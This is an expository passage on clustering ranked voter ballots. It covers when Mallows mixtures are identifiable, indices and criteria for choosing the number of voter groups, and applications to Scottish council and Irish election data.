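### When the groups can be recovered

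EM may fail because it stops at a poor solution or because two different mixtures give every ballot the same probability. In the second case, even unlimited data isn't enough to find the right groups. A model is identifiable if no two different mixtures match in this way. Until 2014, nobody had proved that a mixture of just two Mallows models was identifiable.

In *Learning Mixtures of Ranking Models*, Awasthi, Sheffet and colleagues (2014) proved this and gave an algorithm that finds both centres exactly from enough complete rankings. It starts with how often each candidate is ranked first. In a group with φ = 1/2 and centre ABCD, A, B, C and D come first with probabilities 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15, so you can read the centre's order from these frequencies alone. If half the voters belong to this group and half to one centred on DCBA, the candidates come first 30, 20, 20 and 30 per cent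 of the time, and these combined frequencies no longer show the two orders.

The algorithm therefore also counts how often each set of three candidates takes the top three places. Within one group, this frequency is proportional to the product of the three candidates' first-place probabilities. Across the electorate, it is the sum of two such products, one for each group. A three-way table can usually be split into two such products in only one way, which isn't true of a two-way table. The split gives the first-place probabilities in each group and the top of each centre. The algorithm then works out the remaining places. It uses a separate procedure for groups that are nearly identical.

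The number of ballots in the theorem grows only as a power of the number of candidates and a few other quantities, but the exponents are enormous. For ten candidates and two equal groups with φ = 1/2, one of those quantities is already above 10²⁶. The theorem therefore answers the question in principle but gives no guarantee for a real election.

Awasthi and colleagues also compared their algorithm with EM on artificial elections with ten candidates and five million ballots. They chose the shares and spreads at random. The table gives the percentage of 20 runs in which each algorithm found both centres exactly.

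| Distance between centres | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 35 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 0% | 0% | 10% | 30% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Awasthi and colleagues | 10% | 40% | 70% | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

EM failed in 40 per cent of runs even when the centres were exact opposites. The runs started from random centres and typically did not converge, so the figures reflect poor starting points more than how EM performs with a good initial clustering. Even so, they are a reason not to trust a single run.

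*Efficiently Learning Mixtures of Mallows Models* (Liu and Moitra, 2018) extended the guarantee to any fixed number of groups. Every two groups must differ noticeably, and none may be close to random voting. The theorem also requires at least 10k² candidates for k groups (40 for two groups, 90 for three), so it doesn't cover ordinary elections.

They also proved a lower bound on the number of ballots any method needs. Let μ be the largest difference between the probabilities that two groups assign to the same set of rankings. In the worst case, learning k groups to within μ takes at least about (1/μ)^(2k − 1) ballots. For μ = 0.1, that is 1,000 ballots for two groups, 100,000 for three and a billion for five. The worst case involves groups that overlap heavily. When the centres are far apart, an earlier method by Flavio Chierichetti and colleagues recovers them quickly by simple clustering.

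### Rankings that are too short

All these guarantees rely on ballots that compare more than two candidates. Awasthi and colleagues point out that if two equal groups have opposite centres and the same φ, the electorate splits evenly on every pair. Asking each voter about only one pair would then give the same results as if everyone answered at random, however many people took part.

Rankings of three candidates can also be too short to distinguish two electorates. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *MoPLEx*. In one electorate, half the voters rank the candidates ABCD and half rank them BADC. In another, half rank them ABDC and half rank them BACD. For any three of the four candidates, the two electorates produce the same rankings in the same proportions. For A, C and D, for instance, half the voters in each electorate rank them ACD and half rank them ADC. Only rankings of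 all four candidates distinguish the electorates. Ballots truncated after two places don't, since both electorates cast (A, B) and (B, A) equally often.

Li and colleagues then used a simulation to test how much the length of the rankings matters. They were studying people who rank a language model's answers by different criteria, so they gave each artificial item one score per group, and each group ranked the items by its own score. With three or four groups, clustering voters by their rankings of two items did no better than random guessing. Clustering recovered the groups when voters ranked more than 2k items, where k is the number of groups.

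The simulation used Plackett–Luce models, which fill the ballot from the top according to fixed weights, rather than Mallows models. Zhao, Piech and Xia had proved in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* that a mixture of k Plackett–Luce models is not identifiable with 2k − 1 or fewer items. That exact threshold may not apply to Mallows mixtures, but the examples with two and four candidates don't depend on the Plackett–Luce model.

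### Voters who don't follow the model

Real voters may not scatter around a centre in the way a Mallows model requires. For the ABCD camp among the nine voters, for example, the rankings ABDC, ACBD and BACD are all at distance 1 from the camp's centre, so a Mallows model must give them the same probability, about 9 per cent each with the fitted φ. In fact, 40 per cent of the camp cast ABDC and nobody cast the other two. Five voters are weak evidence, but if 500 voted in the same proportions, the model would clearly be wrong. The voters all rank A first and B second but are divided over C and D, and a single spread parameter can't represent that difference.

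How rankings scatter around the consensus also varies between subjects. *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics* (Alimohammadi and Asgari, 2025) replaces Kendall distance with the sum of the candidates' changes in position, each raised to a power α estimated from the data. The estimate was 1.09 for American college basketball rankings and 0.44 for football rankings, so large changes in position are relatively more common in football, and no fixed distance would fit both sports equally well.

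One response is to use a more flexible model. Lee and Yu (2012), in *Mixtures of weighted distance-based models for ranking data*, give different weights to different parts of the ranking. Gormley and Murphy (2008) looked for Irish voting blocs with a mixture that isn't based on distances. But more flexible models have more parameters to estimate, and their groups can be harder to describe.

Another response is to keep partial membership without modelling how voters produce their ballots. *A distribution-free-soft-clustering method for preference rankings* (D'Ambrosio and Heiser, 2019) does this with a method by Adi Ben-Israel and Cem Iyigun. In its basic form, a voter's probability of belonging to a group is inversely proportional to their distance from its centre. A voter at distances 1 and 5 from two groups' centres belongs to the nearer group with probability 5/6, compared with 16/17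 in the Mallows example.

The two rules differ more for voters far from both centres. At distances 10 and 14, the Mallows probability with φ = 1/2 is still 16/17, because the difference between the distances is still 4. The inverse-distance rule gives 14/24, or 58 per cent, because the ratio of the distances is now closer to 1. The inverse-distance result seems more sensible for a voter who fits neither group well. But that rule gives the same answer whether the groups are tight or loose, whereas fitting a Mallows mixture estimates from the ballots how much a disagreement should count.

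D'Urso and Vitale (2022), in *A Kemeny Distance-Based Robust Fuzzy Clustering for Preference Data*, take the treatment of unusual voters further. Their centres are medoids, and they replace the distance with

1 − exp(−βD²),

where D is twice the Kendall distance for complete rankings and β depends on how varied the ballots are. The result is close to 1 for any distant ballot, so a voter far from every centre has nearly equal membership in all groups. With β = 0.01 and memberships inversely proportional to this quantity, a voter at distances 1 and 5 belongs to the nearer group with a weight of 94 per cent, almost exactly the Mallows value. At distances 20 and 24 the weight is 50 per cent, while the Mallows probability is still 94. In simulations, the method recovered the groups even when the data included outliers and random rankings.

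Dropping the model still leaves an assumption, the choice of formula for membership. This choice is harder to test than a Mallows mixture because the distance-based rules don't predict how often each ranking should occur. A Mallows mixture does, so an analyst can compare its predictions with the ballots, as with ABDC above.

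## Deciding how many groups there are

Adding a centre never raises the lowest possible total distance, so minimising the total alone always favours more groups. A large fall in the total doesn't prove that the voters form distinct groups. Suppose six voters cast the six possible rankings of A, B and C, one each. No ranking is more popular than any other, but a second centre still cuts the total from 9 to 4, because with ABC and CBA as centres, each of the other four voters is one swap from the nearer centre. Further centres lower the total to 3, 2, 1 and 0.

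The useful question is therefore whether the total falls faster than it would in an electorate without camps.

### Polarisation and diversity

The agreement index, an older measure, averages the winning margins over all pairs of candidates. It is 1 when everyone casts the same ranking and 0 when every pair is tied. Two equal camps with opposite rankings score 0, but so does an electorate in which every ranking is equally common. In 2023 Faliszewski and colleagues designed two indices to distinguish these two cases.

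Let T₁, T₂ and so on be the lowest total distances with one centre, two centres and so on. The first index is

polarisation = 2(T₁ − T₂) / (n × m(m − 1)/2).

T₁ can be at most half of n × m(m − 1)/2, so the index is the drop from T₁ to T₂ as a share of the largest possible T₁. It is 1 when half the voters submit one ranking and the other half submit its reverse, and 0 when all ballots are identical. The nine voters from the earlier sections ranked four candidates, which makes six pairs, and have T₁ = 24 and T₂ = 3, so their polarisation is 2 × (24 − 3)/(9 × 6) ≈ 0.78.

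For comparison, if an electorate casts all 24 rankings of four candidates equally often, its score is at least 0.39. A uniform electorate with eight candidates scores 0.232, because a second centre lowers the average distance from 14 to about 10.75. The score falls to 0.13 for 20 candidates, 0.054 for 100 and 0.024 for 500.

Taking two opposite rankings as the centres closely reproduces these figures and explains the decline. With m candidates, a voter at distance d from one centre is at distance m(m − 1)/2 − d from the other, so the second centre helps only voters clearly nearer to one centre than the other. With 500 candidates, the maximum distance is 124,750 and most random rankings are within about 1,900 of the halfway point, so nearly all voters are about equally far from both centres.

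A polarisation score is therefore hard to interpret without the uniform score for the same number of candidates. The score also depends on the sizes of the camps. If a share p of the voters, at most one half, casts one ranking and the rest cast its reverse, the score is 2p. With eight candidates, an opposed minority of 11 per cent gives a score of 0.22, slightly less than the uniform score.

The second index uses the whole sequence of totals:

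diversity = (T₁ + T₂/2 + T₃/3 + …) / (n × m(m − 1)/2).

Two equal, opposite camps always score 0.5, because every term after the first is zero. The nine voters score (24 + 3/2 + 1/3)/54 = 0.48. The six voters who each cast a different ranking of A, B and C score 0.71, because their total falls slowly after the second centre.

The final division doesn't make elections of different sizes fully comparable. For uniform electorates, the index rises slightly faster than in proportion to the number of candidates, and it also depends on the number of voters. With 96 voters, the total reaches zero with at most 96 centres, whereas a full uniform electorate with eight candidates has 40,320 different rankings. Faliszewski and colleagues considered dividing by the highest possible value, but that value is hard to compute, and the index would still depend on the number of voters.

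The indices were tested on 292 elections, most of them artificial, with eight candidates and 96 voters. Each index tended to be higher the closer an election was to the extreme case it should detect (identical ballots, two opposite camps or a near-uniform electorate), with correlations between index and distance stronger than −0.9. This supports using the indices to compare elections of the same size.

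### Whole cost curves

The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on in the diversity index are a choice, and later work used different ones. In 2025 Faliszewski and colleagues avoided choosing weights by comparing electorates' curves of average distance per voter for k from 1 to 8. One electorate is clearly more diverse than another if its curve is at least as high at every k.

They applied this to nine kinds of structured electorate with eight candidates, mostly counting each allowed ranking once. The table lists seven of the nine from most to least diverse.

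| Which rankings voters can cast | Number of rankings |
|---|---|
| Caterpillar: take the candidates in a fixed order and put each in the highest or lowest free place | 128 |
| Nearest to farthest, for candidates placed in three dimensions | up to 2,311 |
| Nearest to farthest, for candidates placed in a plane (tied with the next row) | up to 351 |
| Single-peaked on a circle | 512 |
| Single-peaked on a line | 128 |
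| Single-crossing (tied with the next row) | 29 |
| Nearest to farthest, for candidates placed on a line | 29 |

The number of different rankings is a poor guide to diversity. Caterpillar and single-peaked electorates both have only 128 rankings, but caterpillar electorates come first for diversity and single-peaked electorates come near the bottom. In a caterpillar electorate, voters who disagree about the first candidate put that candidate at opposite ends of the ballot, so they disagree on all seven pairs that include that candidate. The reverse of every allowed ranking is also allowed, and many voters remain far from the nearest centre.

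The curves can also cross. One common way to generate single-peaked ballots makes all 128 rankings equally likely. Another picks the top candidate at random and then repeatedly adds the next candidate to the left or right with equal probability. Two of the possible ballots run straight from one end of the line to the other. The second method produces one of these 25 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for the first. The second method's electorates have a higher average distance with one centre but a lower one with two or more. They are more polarised and less diverse, which could be missed with a single number.

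### The elbow

The simplest way to choose the number of groups is to find the elbow, the point after which adding another group reduces the total distance to the centres much less. For the nine voters, the total falls by 21 when going from one group to two, then by only 2 and 1 for the next two groups, so the elbow is at two. *Proportional Ranking in Primary Elections* (2022) used this rule on ballots from an Israeli party primary, running k-means with k from 1 to 10.

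The six voters with six different rankings also have a clear elbow at two groups, since their total falls by 5 when a second group is added and by 1 for each group after that. The elbow shows where extra centres stop helping much, but the groups may still be arbitrary divisions of a continuous spread of opinion. Some curves, such as the one for the sushi rankings, have no clear elbow. A curve also can't bend at its first point, so the rule can't directly select a single group.

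### The silhouette score

The silhouette compares each voter's distance from their own group with the distance from the next nearest one:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b).

Here a is the voter's average distance from the other members of their group, and b is their average distance from the members of the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is negative for a voter who is closer to another group than to their own. Analysts average the score over all voters and choose the k with the highest average.

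With two groups, each of the three ABCD voters has a = 0.5 and b = 5.75, so each scores 0.91. A voter alone in a group scores 0, as is usual. The average scores for the best groupings of the nine voters are as follows.

| Groups | Lowest total distance | Average silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.89 |

The silhouette is highest with three groups, although the third only separates ABCD from ABDC, which are one swap apart. Everyone in each of these groups casts the same ballot, so a = 0 and the score is 1, however close the other group is. Popular ballots can therefore produce high silhouettes for groups that barely differ. In a study of European Parliament votes, *Multiple Partitioning of Multiplex Signed Networks* (2018) similarly warns that small gains sometimes come from splitting off a single item, and recommends also examining how the groups change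 as k increases.

The silhouette needs at least two groups, so it can't show that an electorate has only one. The six voters with six different rankings have an average silhouette of 0.36 for two groups and 0.33 for three. The higher score for two means little here, and the low scores are a better sign of that than the elbow.

Duchin and Tapp tested the silhouette on artificial elections with nine candidates and 1,000 voters. They generated each ballot by starting from its camp's central ranking and repeatedly swapping a random pair of neighbouring candidates, with a probability p of stopping before each swap. With two camps, two groups scored highest even when the camps were very diffuse. With three camps, two and three groups scored about equally well for p up to 0.14, or an average of about six or more swaps per ballot. Two of the three centres were only 14 swaps apart, while the third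 was 20 swaps from one and 32 from the other, so combining the two closer camps was a reasonable summary.

When Duchin and Tapp set k = 3, partitioning around medoids still found the centres of the three camps at almost every value of p, and its rare errors were single swaps. Determining the number of groups was harder than finding the groups once that number was set. The number can also be ambiguous in real elections. In the Scottish ward of Pentland Hills, for example, the silhouette score is highest for two groups but also high for three.

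### Information criteria

A mixture model gives every ballot a probability, so an analyst can compare how well different numbers of groups account for the ballots. Extra groups never make the best fit worse, so information criteria add a penalty for complexity. The most common is the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = −2 log L + q log n,

where L is the probability of the whole profile under the best-fitting mixture and q is the number of parameters. The lowest value is best.

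A Mallows mixture with k groups has k − 1 free shares, k spread parameters and k central rankings. A central ranking is not a number, so how many parameters it should count as is debatable. The choice of count matters for the nine voters.

| Groups | BIC, each centre counted as one parameter | BIC, centres not counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.1 | 58.9 |
| 2 | 42.5 | 38.1 |
| 3 | 43.7 | 37.1 |

The first count favours two groups and the second favours three. With thousands of voters, the fit usually matters much more than the penalty, but BIC can then favour too many groups. A single Mallows model fits a camp badly if its members are divided over just one pair of candidates. The gain from splitting such a camp grows in proportion to n, while the penalty grows only with log n, so BIC will eventually favour the split.

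*Model based clustering of multinomial count data* (2022), which deals with counts instead of rankings, notes that BIC can overestimate the number of groups. It uses the integrated complete likelihood (ICL) instead, which adds a penalty for uncertain membership:

ICL = BIC − 2 × the sum of w log w,

where w is a voter's probability of belonging to a group, and the sum covers all voters and groups. A voter who certainly belongs to one group adds nothing. One who is equally likely to belong to either of two groups adds 1.39. ICL therefore favours groups that are clearly separate, even when overlapping groups predict the ballots better.

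In *Efficient and accurate inference for mixtures of Mallows models with Spearman distance*, Crispino, Mollica and colleagues (2022) took another approach to overfitting. They plotted BIC against k and chose the elbow instead of the minimum. Their Mallows model uses the squared distance between positions, so its centres are Borda rankings. They simulated datasets with 2,000 voters and 25 items, using two, three or four true groups and three levels of separation. Choosing the elbow gave the right number of groups in at least 96 of 100 datasets in every setting, even when the groups overlapped so much that the fitted model put 10 to 14 per cent of the voters in the wrong group. They say that, in practice, researchers should also consider the groups' sizes and separation and any prior knowledge.

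Crispino and colleagues chose three groups for a survey of 507 Italians who ranked their top five of eleven literary genres. BIC fell markedly up to three groups, and with five or more, one group was always negligibly small. The three groups differed in age and education, which the model hadn't used. The number of groups can also depend on the distance, as in their example of 130 students who ranked seven sports. Mixtures based on Kendall distance, the squared distance and two other models each supported two groups. In the best-fitting model, one group preferred individual sports and the other team sports. A mixture based on Hamming distance, which counts how many items have different positions, supported a single group.

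Researchers still use the lowest BIC to choose the number of groups. In a worked example, *MSmix* (2024), which describes software for these mixtures, fits one to six groups and chooses three because that number gives the lowest BIC.

Bayesian analysts often use the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the ballots averaged over all the centres, shares and spreads that a model allows. This average penalises complexity, because a model with many groups spreads its probability over more possible electorates. *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* (2024) tested it on rankings of five items from two groups with opposite centres. Plotted against the number of groups, the marginal likelihood had a clear elbow at two for both 200 and 1,000 voters. But with 200 voters it kept rising after that, so choosing the highest value would have given more than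 two groups in every dataset. The data came from a Mallows mixture, so a poor choice of model can't explain the extra groups.

### Letting the number of groups vary

All these rules require a separate fit for each k. A Dirichlet process mixture instead lets the number of groups change while the algorithm is running. Zuccato and colleagues developed a version for Mallows models in June 2026. It reconsiders the voters one at a time, choosing a group for each at random with probabilities proportional to these weights:

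existing group: number of other members × probability of the voter's ballot in that group

new group: ψ / m!

ψ controls how readily new groups form. The factor 1/m! appears because a new group's centre is equally likely to be any ranking, so every ballot is equally likely when averaged over the possible centres.

Suppose eight of the nine voters are already in their two camps, both with φ = 1/2, and the algorithm reaches the CDBA voter. The group of three DCBA voters has a weight of 3 × 0.102 = 0.305, and the other camp has a weight of 5 × 0.006 = 0.032. With ψ = 1, a new group has a weight of 1/24 = 0.042 and forms with probability 11 per cent. With ψ = 0.025, that probability falls to 0.3 per cent.

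After each pass through the voters, the algorithm updates the groups' centres and spreads, repeating this tens of thousands of times. Groups appear and disappear between passes. Counting them often gives too many, especially when ψ is large, because small temporary groups keep forming. Zuccato and colleagues therefore record how often each pair of voters shares a group, and use these frequencies to produce a final grouping. The number of groups depends on the data, ψ and the method of turning the frequencies into groups.

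Zuccato and colleagues compared this with the elbow rule that Vitelli and colleagues had used for Bayesian Mallows mixtures, which picks the number of groups from a bend in the distances within groups. They simulated 60 datasets, each with 30 candidates and 100 voters in groups of 50, 25 and 25. The first group's centre was an order of all the candidates, the second's was the reverse of that order, and the third's was the first order with its top and bottom halves swapped. They drew complete rankings from a Mallows model for each group and then hid most of the information. In half the datasets, each voter revealed only the top of the ranking, about eight candidates on average. In the other half, each voter revealed about 30 of the 435 pairwise preferences, chosen at random.

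| Information from each voter | Dirichlet process found three | Elbow at three | Elbow elsewhere | No clear elbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 top candidates | 28 of 30 (93%) | 17 (57%) | 7 | 6 |
| About 30 pairs | 26 of 30 (87%) | 10 (33%) | 11 | 9 |

When the new method found three groups without being given the number in advance, its groupings were about as accurate as those of a mixture model with k fixed at three.

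But the simulation favours the new method because the simulated ballots come from the kind of model the method assumes. The method opens a new group when a ballot is improbable under the existing Mallows models. A cluster of improbable ballots does indicate another group in these data, but among real voters it may come from one camp whose members disagree mainly about a few candidates. The method could split that camp, just as BIC can. The elbow rule in the test also used Mallows mixtures, but it depends less directly on the exact probabilities. Every dataset also had the same three centres and group sizes, so the test doesn't show how often the method finds groups in an electorate that has none. Zuccato and colleagues also didn't compare the method with the silhouette or BIC on these datasets.

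Zuccato and colleagues also applied both methods to film ratings from 206 people, where the true number of groups is unknown. In the elbow plot, two, six and eight groups all looked reasonable. The Dirichlet process gave two groups a probability of about 98 per cent, but the standard procedure for extracting a final grouping did not produce a meaningful division into two. They therefore applied ordinary clustering to the table of how often each pair of people shared a group, and confirmed the choice of two with an elbow plot and silhouette scores.

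## What clustering finds in real elections

Nobody knows the true groups in a real electorate, so Duchin and Tapp tested their methods on artificial elections before applying them to Scottish ballots, where party labels offer a partial check.

### Artificial camps

The first test has five candidates and two camps, with 300 and 700 voters scattered around opposite rankings. PAM, the local search that picks its centres from the ballots cast, found both rankings, ABCDE and EDCBA, every time, over several runs and versions of the electorate. Its groups had close to 300 and 700 members but didn't match the original camps exactly, because some voters' rankings were closer to the other camp's centre. k-means put only about 1 per cent of the ballots in a different group.

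A harder test than opposite rankings uses nine candidates and two central rankings that disagree on 29 of the 36 pairs. The ballots come from the random swaps described in the previous section, where p is the chance of stopping before each swap, so a lower p scatters the ballots more widely. PAM found both centres exactly at every value of p from 0.5 down to 0.02. At p = 0.02, voters make 49 swaps on average, but many of these undo earlier ones, so the ballots still lean towards their centre.

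This way of generating ballots helps PAM. In each camp, a fraction of about p of the voters stop before the first swap and cast the central ranking. Even at p = 0.02, that is about six of the 300 voters and 14 of the 700, so PAM can choose both correct centres. In a real camp, every voter might depart from the shared ranking in some way, and PAM would then have to use a nearby ballot as the centre.

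### When the camps leave no choice

If two camps are compact and far apart, every optimal clustering separates them, whichever distance the analyst uses. The table shows how far apart the camps' rankings, x and y, must be under the stability theorem in Duchin and Tapp. As before, r is the largest distance from a ballot to its own camp's ranking, and α is the smaller camp's share of the voters.

| What the centres minimise | Under one distance | Under both distances |
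|---|---|---|
| Largest distance to a voter | more than 4r | more than 10r |
| Sum of distances to voters | more than (4 + 2/α)r | more than (10 + 8/α)r |

The section on splitting voters into groups proves the bound for the sum under one distance. The last column covers any second distance that is always between half and double the first, as is the case with Kendall distance and half the footrule.

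For the sum of distances, the argument starts with the second distance. Every ballot is within 2r of its own camp's ranking, so the best pair of centres has an average distance of at most 2r. At least one voter near x must then be within 2r/α of a centre. Any other voter near x is within 2r of that voter under the first distance and within 4r under the second, and so is within 4r + 2r/α of the centre.

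By the same reasoning, some voter near y is within 2r/α of a centre, which is at most 4r/α under the first distance. If x and y are more than R apart, that centre is more than R − 2r − 4r/α from every voter near x, and more than half of this under the second distance. Voters near x therefore prefer their own centre if

(R − 2r − 4r/α) / 2 ≥ 4r + 2r/α,

which rearranges to R ≥ (10 + 8/α)r.

Few real elections meet the conditions for either guarantee, because a single stray ballot is enough to break them. Elections in the Scottish data most often have seven candidates, and two ballots that rank seven candidates are at most 21 apart. For two equal camps, the guarantee under Kendall distance alone requires every ballot to be within 2.5 of its camp's centre. The guarantee for both distances requires every ballot to be within 0.5, which is the distance added by a single weak disagreement.

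The theorem does not cover weakly divided electorates. A program will still report a best pair of centres for them, but that pair may depend on which distance is used, or may separate voters who have much in common.

### One ward in Edinburgh

Duchin and Tapp arbitrarily picked one ward, Pentland Hills in the 2017 council election, to examine in detail. Its voters cast 11,315 valid ballots for seven candidates and elected four councillors (the paper gives the number elected as three). The official count, City of Edinburgh Council's *Ward 2 Pentland Hills* (2017), gives these first preferences.

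| Party | Candidates | First preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Bruce, Webber | 4,670 (41%) |
| Scottish National Party (SNP) | Gardiner, Noreikiene | 3,262 (29%) |
| Labour | Henderson | 2,334 (21%) |
| Liberal Democrat | Farthing | 560 (5%) |
| Green | Weston | 489 (4%) |

The average ballot ranked 3.2 candidates, and 69 per cent of voters ranked three or fewer. Voters cast 1,238 of the 8,659 possible ballots. Eighteen of these account for more than half the votes, while 660 ballots each came from a single voter. According to the slides *Ballot Clustering Algorithms* by Tapp, Duchin and Shmoys, the most common ballot was (Bruce, Webber) with 1,342 votes, followed by (Webber, Bruce) with 759, (Gardiner, Noreikiene) with 578 and Henderson alone with 494.

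With k = 2, the best position-based clustering has groups of 6,513 and 4,802 voters. One centre is always (Bruce, Webber). The other starts with Gardiner and Noreikiene, then adds the Green candidate, the Labour candidate or both, depending on the method. With k = 3, every method gives the same centres: the two Conservatives, the two SNP candidates followed by the Green, and a ballot with only the Liberal Democrat and Labour candidates. (The paper prints this last centre with Farthing first. Henderson had four times as many first preferences, so the order may be a slip.)

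The clustering used no party labels, but the three groups align closely with the party of each voter's first choice. They have 5,077, 3,750 and 2,488 voters, close to the first-preference totals for the Conservatives (4,670), the SNP and Greens together (3,751), and Labour and the Liberal Democrats together (2,894).

Although silhouette scores favour two groups, the ballots give a good reason to use three. With Kendall distance and k = 2, the centres are (Bruce, Webber) and (Gardiner, Noreikiene, Weston). The 494 people who ranked only Henderson have two strong and 13 weak disagreements with the first centre, and three strong and 15 weak ones with the second. Weak disagreements count half, so the distances are 8.5 and 10.5. These Labour voters join the Conservative group, although they ranked no Conservative, because its centre is the shorter ballot. A third centre with the Labour and Liberal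 Democrat candidates is at most 3.5 away from them.

Three groups still miss some structure. At the three ballot boxes in Balerno, Bruce beat Webber by 928 first preferences to 62, but at the two in Juniper Green, Webber beat Bruce by 370 to 167, according to City of Edinburgh Council. That would fit a party asking its supporters in different neighbourhoods to put different candidates first. The two orders are only one swap apart, so clustering with a small k puts them in the same group. A Mallows mixture might still give each order its own group.

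### The same method in 1,070 elections

The full dataset covers the Scottish council elections of 2007, 2012, 2017 and 2022. The elections had between three and 14 candidates, and nearly all filled three or four seats. *Proportional Representation in Practice* (Bardal, Brill and colleagues, 2025) counts 5,485,379 ballots in the same 1,070 elections. Only 13 per cent are complete, and 14 per cent name a single candidate. Using a method that needs complete rankings would mean discarding most of the ballots or inventing preferences for most voters.

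Duchin and Tapp compared PAM's results with exact solutions from integer programming for k = 2. PAM found the optimal centres in 1,010 elections (94 per cent) with Kendall distance and in 981 (92 per cent) with the position-based distance. Although the search problem is very hard in theory, it causes little trouble for elections of this size.

The exact solutions under the two distances usually matched. With one centre, the same ballot was best under both distances in 74.6 per cent of elections. With two centres, both matched in 73.5 per cent. This is more agreement than the theory suggests, because the stability theorem applies to almost none of these elections and adding a second centre gives the solutions another way to differ.

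The centres here are ballots that voters cast, and many are truncated. Duchin and Tapp interpret the result for one centre as agreement between the Kemeny rule and a rule based on positions, but the Kemeny rule returns a complete ranking. A truncated centre can have a lower total distance than any complete ranking. Suppose that in some group a voters prefer X to Y, b voters prefer Y to X, and t voters rank neither. A centre with X above Y adds b + t/2 to the total, while a centre that leaves them tied adds (a + b)/2. The tie is better whenever

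a − b < t,

that is, when the voters who rank neither candidate outnumber the majority's margin. If 40 voters prefer X, 30 prefer Y and 30 rank neither, putting X first adds 45 and a tie adds 35. Few voters rank the less popular candidates, so good centres tend to be short. They show whom a group supports and leave its opinion of everyone else blank. A short centre also has fewer places to fill, which may explain part of the agreement between the distances.

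The choice between PAM and k-means affects the groups more than the choice of coordinates. On average, switching between pairwise and position coordinates moved 2 per cent of ballots to the other group under k-means and 4 per cent under PAM. Switching from k-means to PAM moved 7 per cent in either coordinate system. Repeated runs of the same method gave almost identical groups, so random starts don't explain these differences. PAM differs from k-means both in using cast ballots as centres and in not squaring the distances, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. For 17 Edinburgh wards, Tapp and colleagues report differences of about 4 per cent between the methods.

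These averages measure how well the methods agree. Agreement doesn't establish that an election has two camps, because both methods must return two groups even where opinion varies smoothly. The groups in Scotland tended to be fairly balanced in size, although neither method aims for balance.

Voters in a balanced group may still rank candidates differently. Bardal and colleagues looked for stricter blocs, in which every member ranks the same set of candidates above all others. In one Midlothian ward in 2012, 2,099 of the 5,132 voters put a Labour candidate first, but only 1,624 ranked both Labour candidates above everyone else. The other 475 ranked only one candidate or put a candidate from another party second. With three seats to fill, a bloc needed 1,711 voters to be entitled to one, and no bloc in the ward was that large.

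In 27.5 per cent of the 1,070 elections, no such bloc was large enough to restrict who should win. Completing the truncated ballots with the later choices of voters who had the same first choices reduced this only to 21.8 per cent, so truncation is not the main reason that strict blocs are rare. Clustering still finds groups in these elections because it only requires each voter to be closer to their own group's centre than to the other group's.

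### Grouping the candidates

Duchin and Tapp also clustered the candidates instead of the voters, grouping them into slates by how far apart voters ranked them. One method chooses central candidates and assigns the others to them. The other starts with each candidate alone and repeatedly merges the closest slates. In Pentland Hills, both methods put the two Conservatives in a slate of their own, whether there were two slates or three. The Green candidate could join either the SNP or the Labour and Liberal Democrat candidates with nearly the same result.

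Party labels are more useful for candidates than for voters, because each candidate's party is on record. In 855 of the elections, at least one of the five main parties had more than one candidate. When dividing the candidates into two slates, the first method separated members of the same party in only eight elections, and the second in only three. A random division would separate them much more often. For example, in a ward with seven candidates and slates of two and five, it would separate any given pair 48 per cent of the time.

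The slates also contain information that the labels don't. Across the dataset, the SNP and the Greens were the most consistently close pair of parties, although one might have expected the SNP to be closest to Labour or the Liberal Democrats. In the 282 elections with seven candidates, the smaller slate most often had two members (164 elections under the first method and 185 under the second).

A two-way division can still place a middle party arbitrarily. Tapp and colleagues describe another method, which tries every pair of slates and measures how far each ballot is from ranking one whole slate above the other. In Pentland Hills, it put the SNP and Greens in one slate and the other three parties in the other. The side that Labour and the Liberal Democrats fall on therefore depends on the method, just as Labour-only voters did not clearly belong to either of two centres.

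### Voting blocs in Ireland

Mixture models can divide an electorate much more finely. *Exploring Voting Blocs Within the Irish Electorate* (Gormley and Murphy, 2008) uses seven campaign polls and an exit poll of 2,498 voters from the 1997 presidential election, and all 29,988 valid ballots from Dublin West in the 2002 general election. Dublin West was one of three constituencies that tried electronic voting.

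They describe each group with a Plackett–Luce model, which gives each candidate a fixed weight. They also tried an extension that William Benter devised for horse racing, which raises the weights to a power between 0 and 1 that depends on the place being filled. A candidate with four times another's weight is four times as likely to come next at a power of 1, twice as likely at 0.5, and equally likely at 0. The power therefore measures how carefully voters choose at each place. Some versions add a group that ranks at random, for voters who fit no other group.

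The presidential election had five candidates. In the exit poll, Gormley and Murphy found four blocs, shown here with each candidate's weight.

| Share of voters | Banotti | McAleese | Nally | Roche | Scallon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 27% | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 23% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 14% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

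One bloc strongly supported Mary McAleese and another strongly supported Mary Banotti, the leading candidates. The largest bloc preferred McAleese but also liked Banotti, and the smallest favoured Rosemary Scallon, a conservative independent. The smallest bloc's share is uncertain, with a standard error of about eight percentage points.

Unlike a central ranking, the weights show how strongly a bloc prefers each candidate. The first two blocs in the table both put McAleese first, but Banotti's weight is 0.25 in one and 0.01 in the other.

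Gormley and Murphy also trace how the blocs formed. They found a single group in the first two polls, in September, and two, three and then four groups in later polls. They connect the changes to campaign events, such as criticism of Adi Roche by former co-workers. But some of the changes may come from the polls themselves. A poll on 22 October gave three blocs, with 14, 55 and 31 per cent of voters. A different company's poll the next day gave four, with 16, 20, 44 and 20 per cent, the last of which voted at random. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a day. The first company interviewed only about 1,000 people per poll, of whom about 150 on average gave no preference, and the second interviewed about 1,100.

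*A mixture of experts model for rank data* (2009) reanalyzed a poll from a month before the election, in which the earlier method had found two blocs. Its model let voters' characteristics influence which bloc they belonged to, and found a more detailed division.

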